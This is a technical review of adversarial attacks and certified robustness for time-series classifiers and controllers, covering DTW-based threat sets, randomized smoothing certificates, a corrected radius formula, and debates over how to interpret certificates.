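Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) introduced an attack called DTW-AR in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*. They proved that, for the same limit, the DTW threat set contains the whole l2 threat set and more, since matching readings at the same step is also an alignment. They count this in favour of DTW because they object that l2 attacks can turn a series into a genuine member of another class. The larger DTW set also contains any such series, so DTW only helps with this problem if a smaller limit is enough to include the harmless changes. Their map of one dataset gives some support for this, since series of the same class lie closer together under DTW.

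DTW-AR searches by gradient descent. Recomputing the best alignment after every step would take time proportional to T², so the attack uses one random alignment throughout. The distance along any single alignment is at least the DTW distance, so a series within the limit along this alignment is also within the DTW limit. With full access to the network, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for every test series.

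*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses warping to train networks. Its framework, RO-TS, alternates between finding a harmful change to each training series and adjusting the network to withstand it. It measures the changes with the global alignment kernel, which adds up e^(−d/ν) over all alignments, where d is the distance along an alignment. Multiplying the logarithm of this sum by −ν gives a smooth approximation of DTW, with an error of at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments. Two series of four readings each have 63 alignments, so the error is at most about 4.1ν. RO-TS samples a few alignments at each step to save time. Neither framework includes a certificate.

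### From an l2 radius to a DTW radius

Liu and colleagues first use percentile smoothing to prove that a detector's decision stays the same for every series within l2 distance r of the window x. They then look for a DTW distance e small enough that every series within DTW distance e of x is also within l2 distance r of x.

DTW is awkward to analyse directly, so the analysis uses the Keogh lower bound, a simpler quantity that never exceeds it. For each step i, let Uᵢ be the highest and Lᵢ the lowest reading of x within w steps of i. These values form an envelope around x. DTW has to match x′ᵢ with some reading of x at most w steps away, and all of those readings lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. If x′ᵢ is 0.3 outside the envelope, the squared difference between it and its match is therefore at least 0.3². The Keogh bound LB(x, x′) is the square root of the sum, over all steps, of the squared distance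 from x′ᵢ to the envelope.

Their lemma sets

e = the infimum of LB(x, x′) over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ > r.

Any series outside the l2 ball has a Keogh bound of at least e, so its DTW distance is also at least e. A series with a DTW distance below e must therefore be inside the ball, where the l2 certificate applies.

To calculate e, Liu and colleagues define Δᵢ as the larger of Uᵢ − xᵢ and xᵢ − Lᵢ, which is how far a reading can move without leaving the envelope. R is the l2 length of the list of Δᵢ, a measure of the envelope's total width, and M is the largest Δᵢ. For the watch with w = 1, these are the values:

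| xᵢ | Lᵢ | Uᵢ | Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| 72 | 70 | 76 | 4 |
| 76 | 72 | 78 | 4 |
| 78 | 76 | 78 | 2 |

Here R = √40 ≈ 6.3. A series can be this far from x and still stay inside the envelope, where its Keogh bound is 0, so e is 0 unless r exceeds R. The watch's l2 radius r is 4, so it gets no DTW certificate.

The condition r > R means that the l2 ball contains everything inside the envelope, including every series made by repeating or skipping readings within the window. The conversion therefore restates part of the l2 guarantee in terms of DTW without protecting any additional series.

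Liu and colleagues' definitions need two corrections. They define an alignment as exactly T pairs, but then i and j would both have to rise at every step, and DTW would equal the l2 distance. The usual definition allows up to 2T − 1 pairs. Liu and colleagues also describe the Keogh bound as strictly smaller than DTW, although both are 0 for the moved spike. The guarantee should therefore cover only distances strictly below e. Otherwise, a certificate with e = 0 would guarantee that no pure warp within the window changes the decision.

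### The error in the closed form

For r > R, the theorem gives

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

The full proof, in an appendix, minimizes the Keogh bound over series outside the l2 ball. It assumes that the minimizing series leaves the envelope at only one step, the one where Δᵢ is largest, but spreading the overshoot over many steps gives a smaller bound.

Suppose x is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 100 steps, with w = 1. Every Δᵢ is 1, so R = 10 and M = 1. There are several ways to reach an l2 distance of 11:

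| | Overshoot at one step | Overshoot at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each overshoot | 3.69 | 0.1 |
| l2 distance from x | 11 | 11 |
| Keogh bound | 3.69 | 1 |

The series in the last column, x′, is 1.1 where x is 0 and −0.1 where x is 1. Shifting the match by one step pairs each 1.1 with a 1 and each −0.1 with a 0. This leaves 99 pairs that differ by 0.1 and one pair at each end that differs by 1.1, so the DTW distance is at most √(0.99 + 2.42) = 1.85. For r just under 11, x′ is outside the l2 ball, but the printed e is about 3.7, which is large enough to include x′.

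The theorem is false, as well as its proof, and a simple detector gives a counterexample. Its score is the sum of the odd-numbered readings minus the sum of the even-numbered ones, all divided by 10, and it raises an alarm when the score is above 5.99. The score is −5 for x and 6 for x′. Noise with standard deviation σ on every reading gives the score the same standard deviation, so the l2 radius of x is 5.99 + 5 = 10.99, assuming exact percentiles. The printed e is 3.67, so the theorem guarantees that x′ won't set off the alarm, but it does.

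The correct radius follows from the triangle inequality. If x′ leaves the envelope by oᵢ at step i, it differs from x there by at most Δᵢ + oᵢ, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R + ‖o‖. Since ‖o‖ is the Keogh bound, every series further than r from x has a bound above r − R. Series whose overshoots are proportional to Δᵢ come as close to this value as we like, so

e = r − R.

In the example, the corrected radius is 0.99. The two formulas agree only when M = R. If any two neighbouring readings differ, at least two of the Δᵢ are above 0 and M is smaller than R, so the printed radius is too large for every certified window that is not completely flat. The error is greatest when r is just above R, where the printed radius is R/M times the correct one. This ratio can be as high as √T, or about 7 for 50 steps. The correction does not change the share of certified windows, because both formulas are positive exactly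 when r > R.

Another appendix extends the method to other norms with the bound e ≥ (rᵖ − Qᵖ)^(1/p), where Q is the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the envelope. But x touches the upper envelope at its highest reading, so Q is always 0. The bound would then make the DTW radius as large as the l2 radius, 10.99 in the example.

### Which windows get a certificate

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server measurements and card payments. COUTA and DeepSVDDTS learn what normal windows have in common, while TimesNet is a general network for time series. The standard settings were windows of 50 steps, w = 4, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies. F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and fell in 11. These are some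 of the results, with the radii as published:

| Dataset | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Windows with a certificate | Average DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 75% | 0.351 |
| UCR-1 | TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25% | 0.011 |
| MSL | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% | 0.057 |
| Water | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99% | 0.120 |
| Swan | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 11% | 0.013 |
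| Credit card | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

The last row has the highest share of certificates in the study, but the smoothed detector is useless. Small alterations hardly ever change its decisions, which are mostly wrong about the anomalies.

Some published radii are larger than the sampling allows. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, r cannot exceed 1.23, and neither formula gives an e above r. Yet the largest DTW radii at these settings are between 2.2 and 2.4. With σ = 0.1, the limit on r is 0.25, but three of the five datasets tested have larger DTW radii, up to 0.47. One possible cause is that the printed formula for bounding percentiles includes one case too many in its sum. With that extra case, the highest of 1,000 scores counts as an upper limit for any percentile, however extreme. A window whose noisy copies all score below the threshold could then get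 almost any radius.

The condition r > R is also easier to meet in windows where the readings change little. For one channel of 50 steps, r = 1.23 exceeds R only if the Δᵢ have a root mean square below 0.17, so readings can hardly change within four steps. For 25 channels, the limit is 0.035. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker results on some datasets to their many channels and greater variance.

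A wider warping window makes certification harder. On the server data, increasing w from 2 to 10 lowered the share of segments with a certificate from 83% to 71% for 50-step segments, and from 49% to 33% for 200-step segments. If DTW could match any two readings in a series, every Δᵢ would be at least the distance from xᵢ to the mean, so R would be at least √T times the standard deviation. For a z-normalised series of 50 steps, this minimum is 7.1, far larger than any r available with σ = 0.5. The certificate therefore works best for nearly flat signals, which warping barely changes anyway.

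### The gain under attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with DTW-AR, using a limit of 1.0. The table gives F1 for an undefended detector, a standard l2-certified defence and their own method.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | l2 defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Server data | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
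| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 18.7% is the difference in percentage points between 0.761 and 0.948 on UCR-1. The certificate does not explain this gain, because the limit of 1.0 is well above the average certified radii and the method calculates e after the detector has made its decision. The two defences must therefore differ in how they smooth the scores. Liu and colleagues use percentiles and can remove noise before detection, which may itself be an improvement. On UCR-1, their smoothed detector already scored 0.949 without an attack, but the table does not give the l2 defence's score without one.

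Scores also differ between experiments by more than some of the gains. The undefended detector scored 0.675 on the server data in the main experiment and 0.575 in this one, a difference of 0.1, while the gain on that data was 0.072. On MSL, the DTW defence scored higher under attack than it did without an attack in the main experiment.

All of these F1 scores use point adjustment, which counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector raises an alarm anywhere during it. One alarm during a 500-step anomaly therefore counts as 500 correct detections, and an attacker who hides the other 499 steps would not lower the score. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues describe such adjustments as heuristic in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*.

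### Other ways to cover changes in timing

A user can check every pure delay by running the classifier on each shifted window. Delays of up to ten whole steps in either direction give only 21 windows of a longer recording. An l2 certificate for each window also covers other small changes to it. The late watch, for example, has a score of 4 and therefore its own l2 radius of 2, although it lies outside the original's radius. Local stretches are too numerous to check this way, since two series of 50 steps have more than 10³⁶ alignments.

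Stretching a whole series by one factor is similar to enlarging a picture. *DeformRS* (2021) certifies image classifiers against shifts, scaling and more flexible deformations by smoothing over random deformations, but its experiments use only images. For scaling, it took 12 seconds, compared with 943 for an earlier method. *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) generalises smoothing to arbitrary transformations and demonstrates it on a time-series classifier for cars. It combines smoothing with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that should include the correct one with a chosen probability.

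Huang and colleagues smooth a classifier of byte sequences by deleting random elements before each vote. They found the usual worst-case argument unworkable for edit distance because the set of edited sequences has a complicated geometry. A simpler argument gives a guarantee for delays. Suppose each reading has a 90% chance of deletion. Moving a window forward one step drops a reading at one end and adds one at the other. Both readings are deleted with probability 0.9² = 81%, which leaves the same series with or without the delay. A one-step delay can therefore change at most 19% of the votes, and a two-step delay at most 34%. However, the classifier receives only about a tenth of the readings, and slight noise on every reading would count as an edit to each one.

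Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, treat a series as an amount spread over time and measure the cost of moving it between steps. The readings must be non-negative and add up to 1, so moving the whole series by one step costs 1. They adapted an image certificate that adds Laplace noise to the movements. If the leading class has probability p, its radius is

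ζ = σ · ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2√2).

The experiments on heartbeat recordings used σ = 0.01 and 100 draws. Even if all the draws agree, they establish only that p is above 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.009. This is less than a hundredth of the size of the change from moving the series by one step. The plot of certified accuracy stops falling beyond a radius of 0.1, but certifying that radius would require p to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1, which 100 draws cannot establish. In a separate test with σ = 0.1, smoothing corrected some successful attacks but helped little against those larger than 0.06.

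*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* gives a guarantee for a window that moves forward in time. The method adds noise only to the readings after the original window, and the guarantee depends on how far the new readings are from the model's earlier forecast. It doesn't cover warping, because the existing readings keep their order and spacing.

A classifier can also ignore speed. *Time-warping invariants of multidimensional time series* (2019) describes iterated sums, features that stay the same under time warping. One example multiplies the square of each change between neighbouring readings by every later change and adds up the results. For 70, 72, 76, 78 the changes are 2, 4 and 2, and the sum is 56. Repeating the first reading adds a change of 0, so the sum is still 56. A classifier that uses only such features therefore gives the same answer however often readings repeat. But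 *Tropical time series, iterated-sums signatures and quasisymmetric functions* (2020) points out that these features cannot distinguish series that differ only in speed. A heart monitor that relied on them alone could miss a racing pulse.

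## Do certified models resist attacks in practice?

A valid certificate holds against every attack inside its threat set. Testing a certified model with real attacks can show how much more robust the model is than its certificate guarantees, and how it behaves beyond its certified radius. In the most detailed test on time series, smoothing made classifiers harder to attack, but on one of the two datasets the smoothed models probably did worse under attack than a classifier that ignores its input.

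### Two limits on the same figure

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly after every allowed change. For the same model and threat set, and ignoring sampling error, certificates and attacks limit it from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, extend the lower limit to inputs the model has not seen. They prove that no attacker limited to changes of size ε can push the expected accuracy below the expected certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that such changes never alter the true label and that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. Chlorine Concentration violates the second condition for any ε above 0.15, since some of its series from different classes are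 no more than 0.3 apart. A change of 0.25 could move one of these series to within 0.05 of a real series from another class, so a prediction counted as an error might be correct.

A wide gap between the certified limit and the smallest successful attack can have several causes. The proof may be loose, as with the recurrent networks that Ko and colleagues verified, where the smallest successful attack was 6 to 15 times the certified limit. Smoothing can also certify a smaller radius than it could when it counts all votes outside the top class as votes for one rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this simplification certifies nothing when the top class has less than half of the votes, while the formula with a separate runner-up still can. For example, if a classifier with twelve classes gives 45% of its votes to the top class and 10% to the runner-up,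 the second formula gives a radius of 0.23 at σ = 0.4, ignoring sampling error.

The number of noise draws also limits the certified radius. With σ = 0.4 and 1,000 draws, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.99, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero no matter how robust the model is.

The attack may also be too weak, which makes the upper limit too high. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that many defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. An attack like this on a smoothed classifier has to change the vote, so it should look for a perturbation that misleads the network on many noisy copies at once. A perturbation that misleads the network only on the clean series may hardly affect the vote.

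### Attacks on smoothed time-series classifiers

Dong and colleagues smoothed three kinds of network: InceptionTime (convolutional), LSTM-FCN (partly recurrent) and MACNN (attention-based). They trained the networks on six single-channel datasets from the UCR archive with five noise levels, and certified each series with 1,000 draws. They ran attacks on two of the datasets, choosing Chlorine Concentration because it was the most vulnerable and CricketX because it was more robust. The attacks used projected gradient descent with an l2 limit, and the smoothed models used σ = 0.4. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

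| Dataset | Size of attack | Plain model | Smoothed model | Smoothed, five networks | Smoothed, one network with five masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 0.50 | 99% | 79% | 54% | 47% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 0.75 | 100% | 93% | 74% | 69% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| CricketX | 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
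| CricketX | 0.50 | 43% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| CricketX | 0.75 | 57% | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| CricketX | 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

An attack of size 0.25 changes a normalised series of 166 steps by about 2%, since the series has an l2 length of √166 = 12.9. Attacks of this size fooled the plain model on nearly every Chlorine Concentration series. Smoothing cut the success rate by almost half, and the self-ensemble, which averages one network's scores over fixed masks, cut it to a quarter. On CricketX, the masks brought little or no benefit over ordinary smoothing, and five separately trained networks did best at every attack size.

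These rates exclude the errors that the models make without an attack. The smoothed models already misclassify about 41% of the Chlorine Concentration series, so a success rate of 24% cannot include those series. If the rates are shares of the correctly classified series, as this suggests, accuracy under an attack of size 0.25 is about 27% for the ordinary smoothed model and 44% for the self-ensemble. A classifier that always predicts the largest class would do better than both, because that class contains about 53% of the test series and no attack could change the prediction. Such a classifier would do badly on CricketX, which has twelve classes. The smoothed model for CricketX keeps an accuracy of about 73% at the same attack size.

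The attack results also put an upper limit on the average certified radius. On Chlorine Concentration, 55% of the smoothed model's series must have a certified radius below 0.25, because an attack of that size succeeded. Another 24% must have a radius below 0.5, another 14% below 0.75, and the rest cannot exceed the cap of 0.99, so the average can be at most 0.43. The published average for the convolutional network is 0.24, which leaves a fair amount of robustness that the certificates don't prove and the attacks don't rule out. On CricketX, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.86 and the published average is 0.81, so most of the robustness that these draws could have certified was certified.

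The comparison assumes that the averages and the attacks cover the same series, and that the attacks targeted the convolutional network. Dong and colleagues do not say which network they attacked, but the other two networks' averages on Chlorine Concentration, 0.49 and 0.48, are too high to fit the attack results.

At an attack size of 1.0, the certificates guarantee nothing, yet the attack still failed on 68% of CricketX series. Part of this gap comes from the number of draws, since 100,000 draws would raise the largest attack size that can be certified to 1.52. Part may also come from a weak attack. Dong and colleagues describe plain projected gradient descent and do not mention averaging its gradients over noisy copies, which would adapt the attack to smoothing and might have made it succeed more often.

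A more recent test covers many more datasets but no certified models. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) attacked three networks that learn from unlabelled series, using all 128 single-channel UCR datasets. Three of the attacks follow the network's gradient, one transfers changes from another network, and one uses an evolutionary search to find a single change for many series without access to the network's internals. The most robust network, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% of its accuracy. Without a certificate, its accuracy under attack has no guaranteed lower limit, and a better attack could reduce it further.

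Kroll also notes that results are hard to compare across papers because attack sizes differ so much. Attacks in the thesis can change every reading by 0.1, which can add up to an l2 distance of 1.29 over 166 steps. That is five times the smallest attack by Dong and colleagues and more than any certificate with σ = 0.4 and 1,000 draws could cover.

### When the average radius rises and the model gets worse

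The average certified radius can make a poor model look robust. These are the results that Dong and colleagues report for the convolutional network without masks on Chlorine Concentration:

| σ | Accuracy | Average radius | Largest possible radius | Average as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 0.188 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.99 | 24% |
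| 0.8 | 56.1% | 0.816 | 1.98 | 41% |
| 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 3.97 | 81% |

The average radius grows more than twentyfold while the accuracy falls almost to the 53% of a constant classifier. The consistency of the votes, shown in the last column, may explain this. Up to σ = 0.4, more noise makes the votes less consistent, as expected. Beyond that they become more consistent again, probably because the network can no longer distinguish the series from the noise and gives nearly every noisy copy the same label. A constant classifier would have an average radius of 3.97, higher than that of any model in the study on this dataset.

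On Synthetic Control, where always giving the same answer is right only 17% of the time, the same kind of network with σ = 1.6 classified 98.7% of the series correctly, but its average radius was 1.18. By this measure, the network that has learned almost nothing appears nearly three times as robust.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a related effect. As the noise grows, the region where the smoothed classifier predicts a particular class can shrink and vanish, and the inputs there are assigned to other classes. Narrow regions vanish first. An average over the whole test set can hide this, because series in the classes whose regions grow get larger radii.

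The study's averages also do not follow the usual definition, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. With an accuracy of 54.8% and a largest radius of 3.97, the usual average could not exceed 2.18, but the published figure is 3.23. If that figure covers only correctly classified series, the usual average would be 1.77. Judging by Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, where the votes are almost unanimous, the largest radii are about 2.48σ. This is close to the cap of the direct formula for 1,000 draws, but above the 2.03σ that the Rényi formula printed in the paper allows at 99.9% confidence. The code may have used the direct formula, which is also valid.

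Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the radius formula, in which the same gain in probability adds far more to the radius on easy inputs than on hard ones. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds about the same amount, even though this corrects a wrong prediction.

They tested whether training could exploit this. On CIFAR-10, they dropped the hardest photographs during training, showed the network the easy ones more often, and chose noise that was more likely to cause mistakes. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 also rose, from 9.4% to 29.0%. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, because the training sacrificed accuracy on many of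 the harder ones.

The average radius has influenced which methods researchers consider the best. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at leading conferences that changed the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius alone and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first, then reporting the highest certified accuracy achieved at that radius across all noise levels. If studies use different numbers of draws, they suggest using many draws to measure how often the base model is right on each input under noise, and comparing those rates.

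Neither recommendation fully solves the problem on Chlorine Concentration. A constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 53% on that dataset at every radius up to the cap, so the results also need to be reported by class.

### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Suppose the watch from the earlier examples records 70, 72, 76, 78, and its classifier correctly labels the series "rising" with a certified radius of 4. An attacker raises the first two readings by 4 and lowers the last two by 4, which gives 74, 76, 72, 74. The change has an l2 length of 8, so the certificate does not cover it. The score falls to −8, and the label changes to "steady". This wrong label is also certified with a radius of 4.

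In a position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that this makes certificates easy to misunderstand. Research papers usually certify clean test inputs with known labels, so they can describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A deployed model may receive inputs that someone has already altered, and the certificate looks the same either way. If the input was altered, the radius may instead measure the distance from an adversarial example back to the correct answer. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because attackers usually stop soon after crossing the decision boundary, but this isn't guaranteed. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) deliberately used large changes to create wrong answers with convincingly large radii.

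Mangal and colleagues reply that a certificate on a received input is still useful if the attacker's limit is known. If an attacker can change a series by at most ε, and the model's certified radius around the received series is at least ε, then the original series lies within that radius and the model would have given it the same answer. In the watch example, a user who knew that changes were always shorter than 4 could conclude that "steady" was also the answer for the original recording. That conclusion is false in the example only because the attacker exceeded the limit.

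Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker with a known limit, but point out that the model's answer on the unaltered input may be wrong. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether such a limit is realistic. It sometimes is for a sensor, because an attacker who can only disturb the signal through electrical interference may be unable to exceed a certain amplitude. But an attacker who controls the software between the sensor and the classifier can replace the whole recording.

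The type of limit matters as much as its size. Cullen and colleagues show that a radius may shrink greatly when converted from one measure of distance to another, such as from an l2 radius to a limit on each reading. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small l2 changes as a minimum requirement rather than a complete defence. They also see it as a tool for building other guarantees, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the change in each pixel.

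A system can use the check while it is running by refusing to answer whenever the radius is too small. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may then try to cause refusals. They also consider smoothing too slow for use in a running system and prefer networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Such a network needs only one run, because the gap between its two highest scores gives a radius. Their objection to smoothing may matter less for sensors that need one answer every few seconds from a small network than for wearable devices, where a thousand runs per answer would drain the battery.

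Mangal and colleagues also argue that a robust model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. If all classes are at least 2ε apart, there is a function that is perfectly accurate, robust to changes of size ε and easy to certify. The result does not show that training will find that function, and it does not apply to Chlorine Concentration at the attack sizes above, because some of its classes are too close together.

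### What a certificate tells the attacker

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how attackers can use certificates to find smaller adversarial examples. While the model's answer is still correct, no change within the certified radius can succeed, so the attacker takes a step longer than that radius. Once the answer is wrong, the attacker can move back towards the original input by almost the new point's certified radius, and the certificate guarantees that the answer will stay wrong.

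In the watch example, the attack's first stage could produce the series 74, 76, 72, 74, at distance 8 from the original. That series has a certified radius of 4, so the attacker can move it almost 4 back towards the original and keep the answer "steady". The new series is just over 4 from the original, which is as close as any adversarial example can be. On images, the attack found smaller changes than comparable attacks 74% more often, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

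The paper recommends keeping certificates and vote shares secret. Publishing them makes it easier for an attacker to find small adversarial changes outside the certified ball, and smaller changes are less likely to be noticed. The guarantee still holds, since the attack has to leave the ball to succeed. Defenders can use the same attack to get an upper limit on the true radius, which is the distance to the adversarial example it finds.

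In the later position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that users who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They propose treating certificates as one input to a wider risk assessment, and testing them on data from the intended application. Mangal and colleagues put more weight on the history of defences that failed against the next attack, a cycle that a certificate ends for the changes it covers.

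### Streams and attackers who adapt

Tests on independent series can understate the damage from an attack on a stream, because the stream's windows overlap. If a monitor uses 50 steps for each output and moves forward one step at a time, one altered reading may affect 50 outputs.

Kumar and colleagues, who certify average performance over a stream, tested their guarantee on spoken digits and on phone recordings of six activities. Their attacker changes only the newest item, trying larger and larger changes and using the first one that causes a mistake. If no change within the remaining budget works, the attacker saves the budget for later. In a second version, the attacker can alter the same item differently in every window.

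Models with added noise stayed above the certified minimum accuracy in both versions, as the proof requires. In the activity data, each item was a block of 250 steps with six channels, and the largest noise level was σ = 10. At that level, accuracy with a two-item window falls by at most 8 percentage points if the average l2 change per block is no more than 1, or 0.026 per reading if spread evenly. The method needs only one noisy copy for each answer, which suits devices that have to respond quickly.

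An attacker may also learn from the system's earlier behaviour, which the usual smoothing proof does not allow for. The proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs that differ only by a fixed shift. Suppose a controller adds noise to each observation and acts on it before receiving the next one. The attacker can learn something about the first noise draw from the first action. If the attacker changes the second observation only after certain actions, the shift depends on the noise, and the two distributions no longer differ by a fixed shift. A classifier does not have this problem if it draws fresh noise for each vote after the attacker has fixed the series.

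Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, repaired the proof for systems that act repeatedly. They show that adapting gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case, where the best strategy is to spend the whole budget on one number in the first observation. If the system reaches its goal with probability p without an attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

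Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B is the l2 length of all the changes over the whole episode. For p = 0.9 and B = 0.5σ, the minimum is 78%. The formula is the same as for a single input, but now one budget has to cover every time step. The guarantee also concerns the final result, so individual actions may change.

The tests covered two simple control problems and two video games, and each guarantee was estimated from 10,000 episodes. The attacker saved its attack budget for moments when a wrong action would do serious damage. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the protected system's guaranteed average score was higher than an unprotected system's actual average under attack. The Pong result covers a single round of about 100 steps, and the guarantees did not extend well to a full game.

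Kumar and colleagues also adapted their attack to the smoothed controllers, using techniques designed for smoothed classifiers. Under this attack, the controllers performed much better than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not determine whether the attack was too weak or the bound was loose for these games. The bound cannot be improved in general, because they constructed a system that performs exactly as badly as the bound allows.
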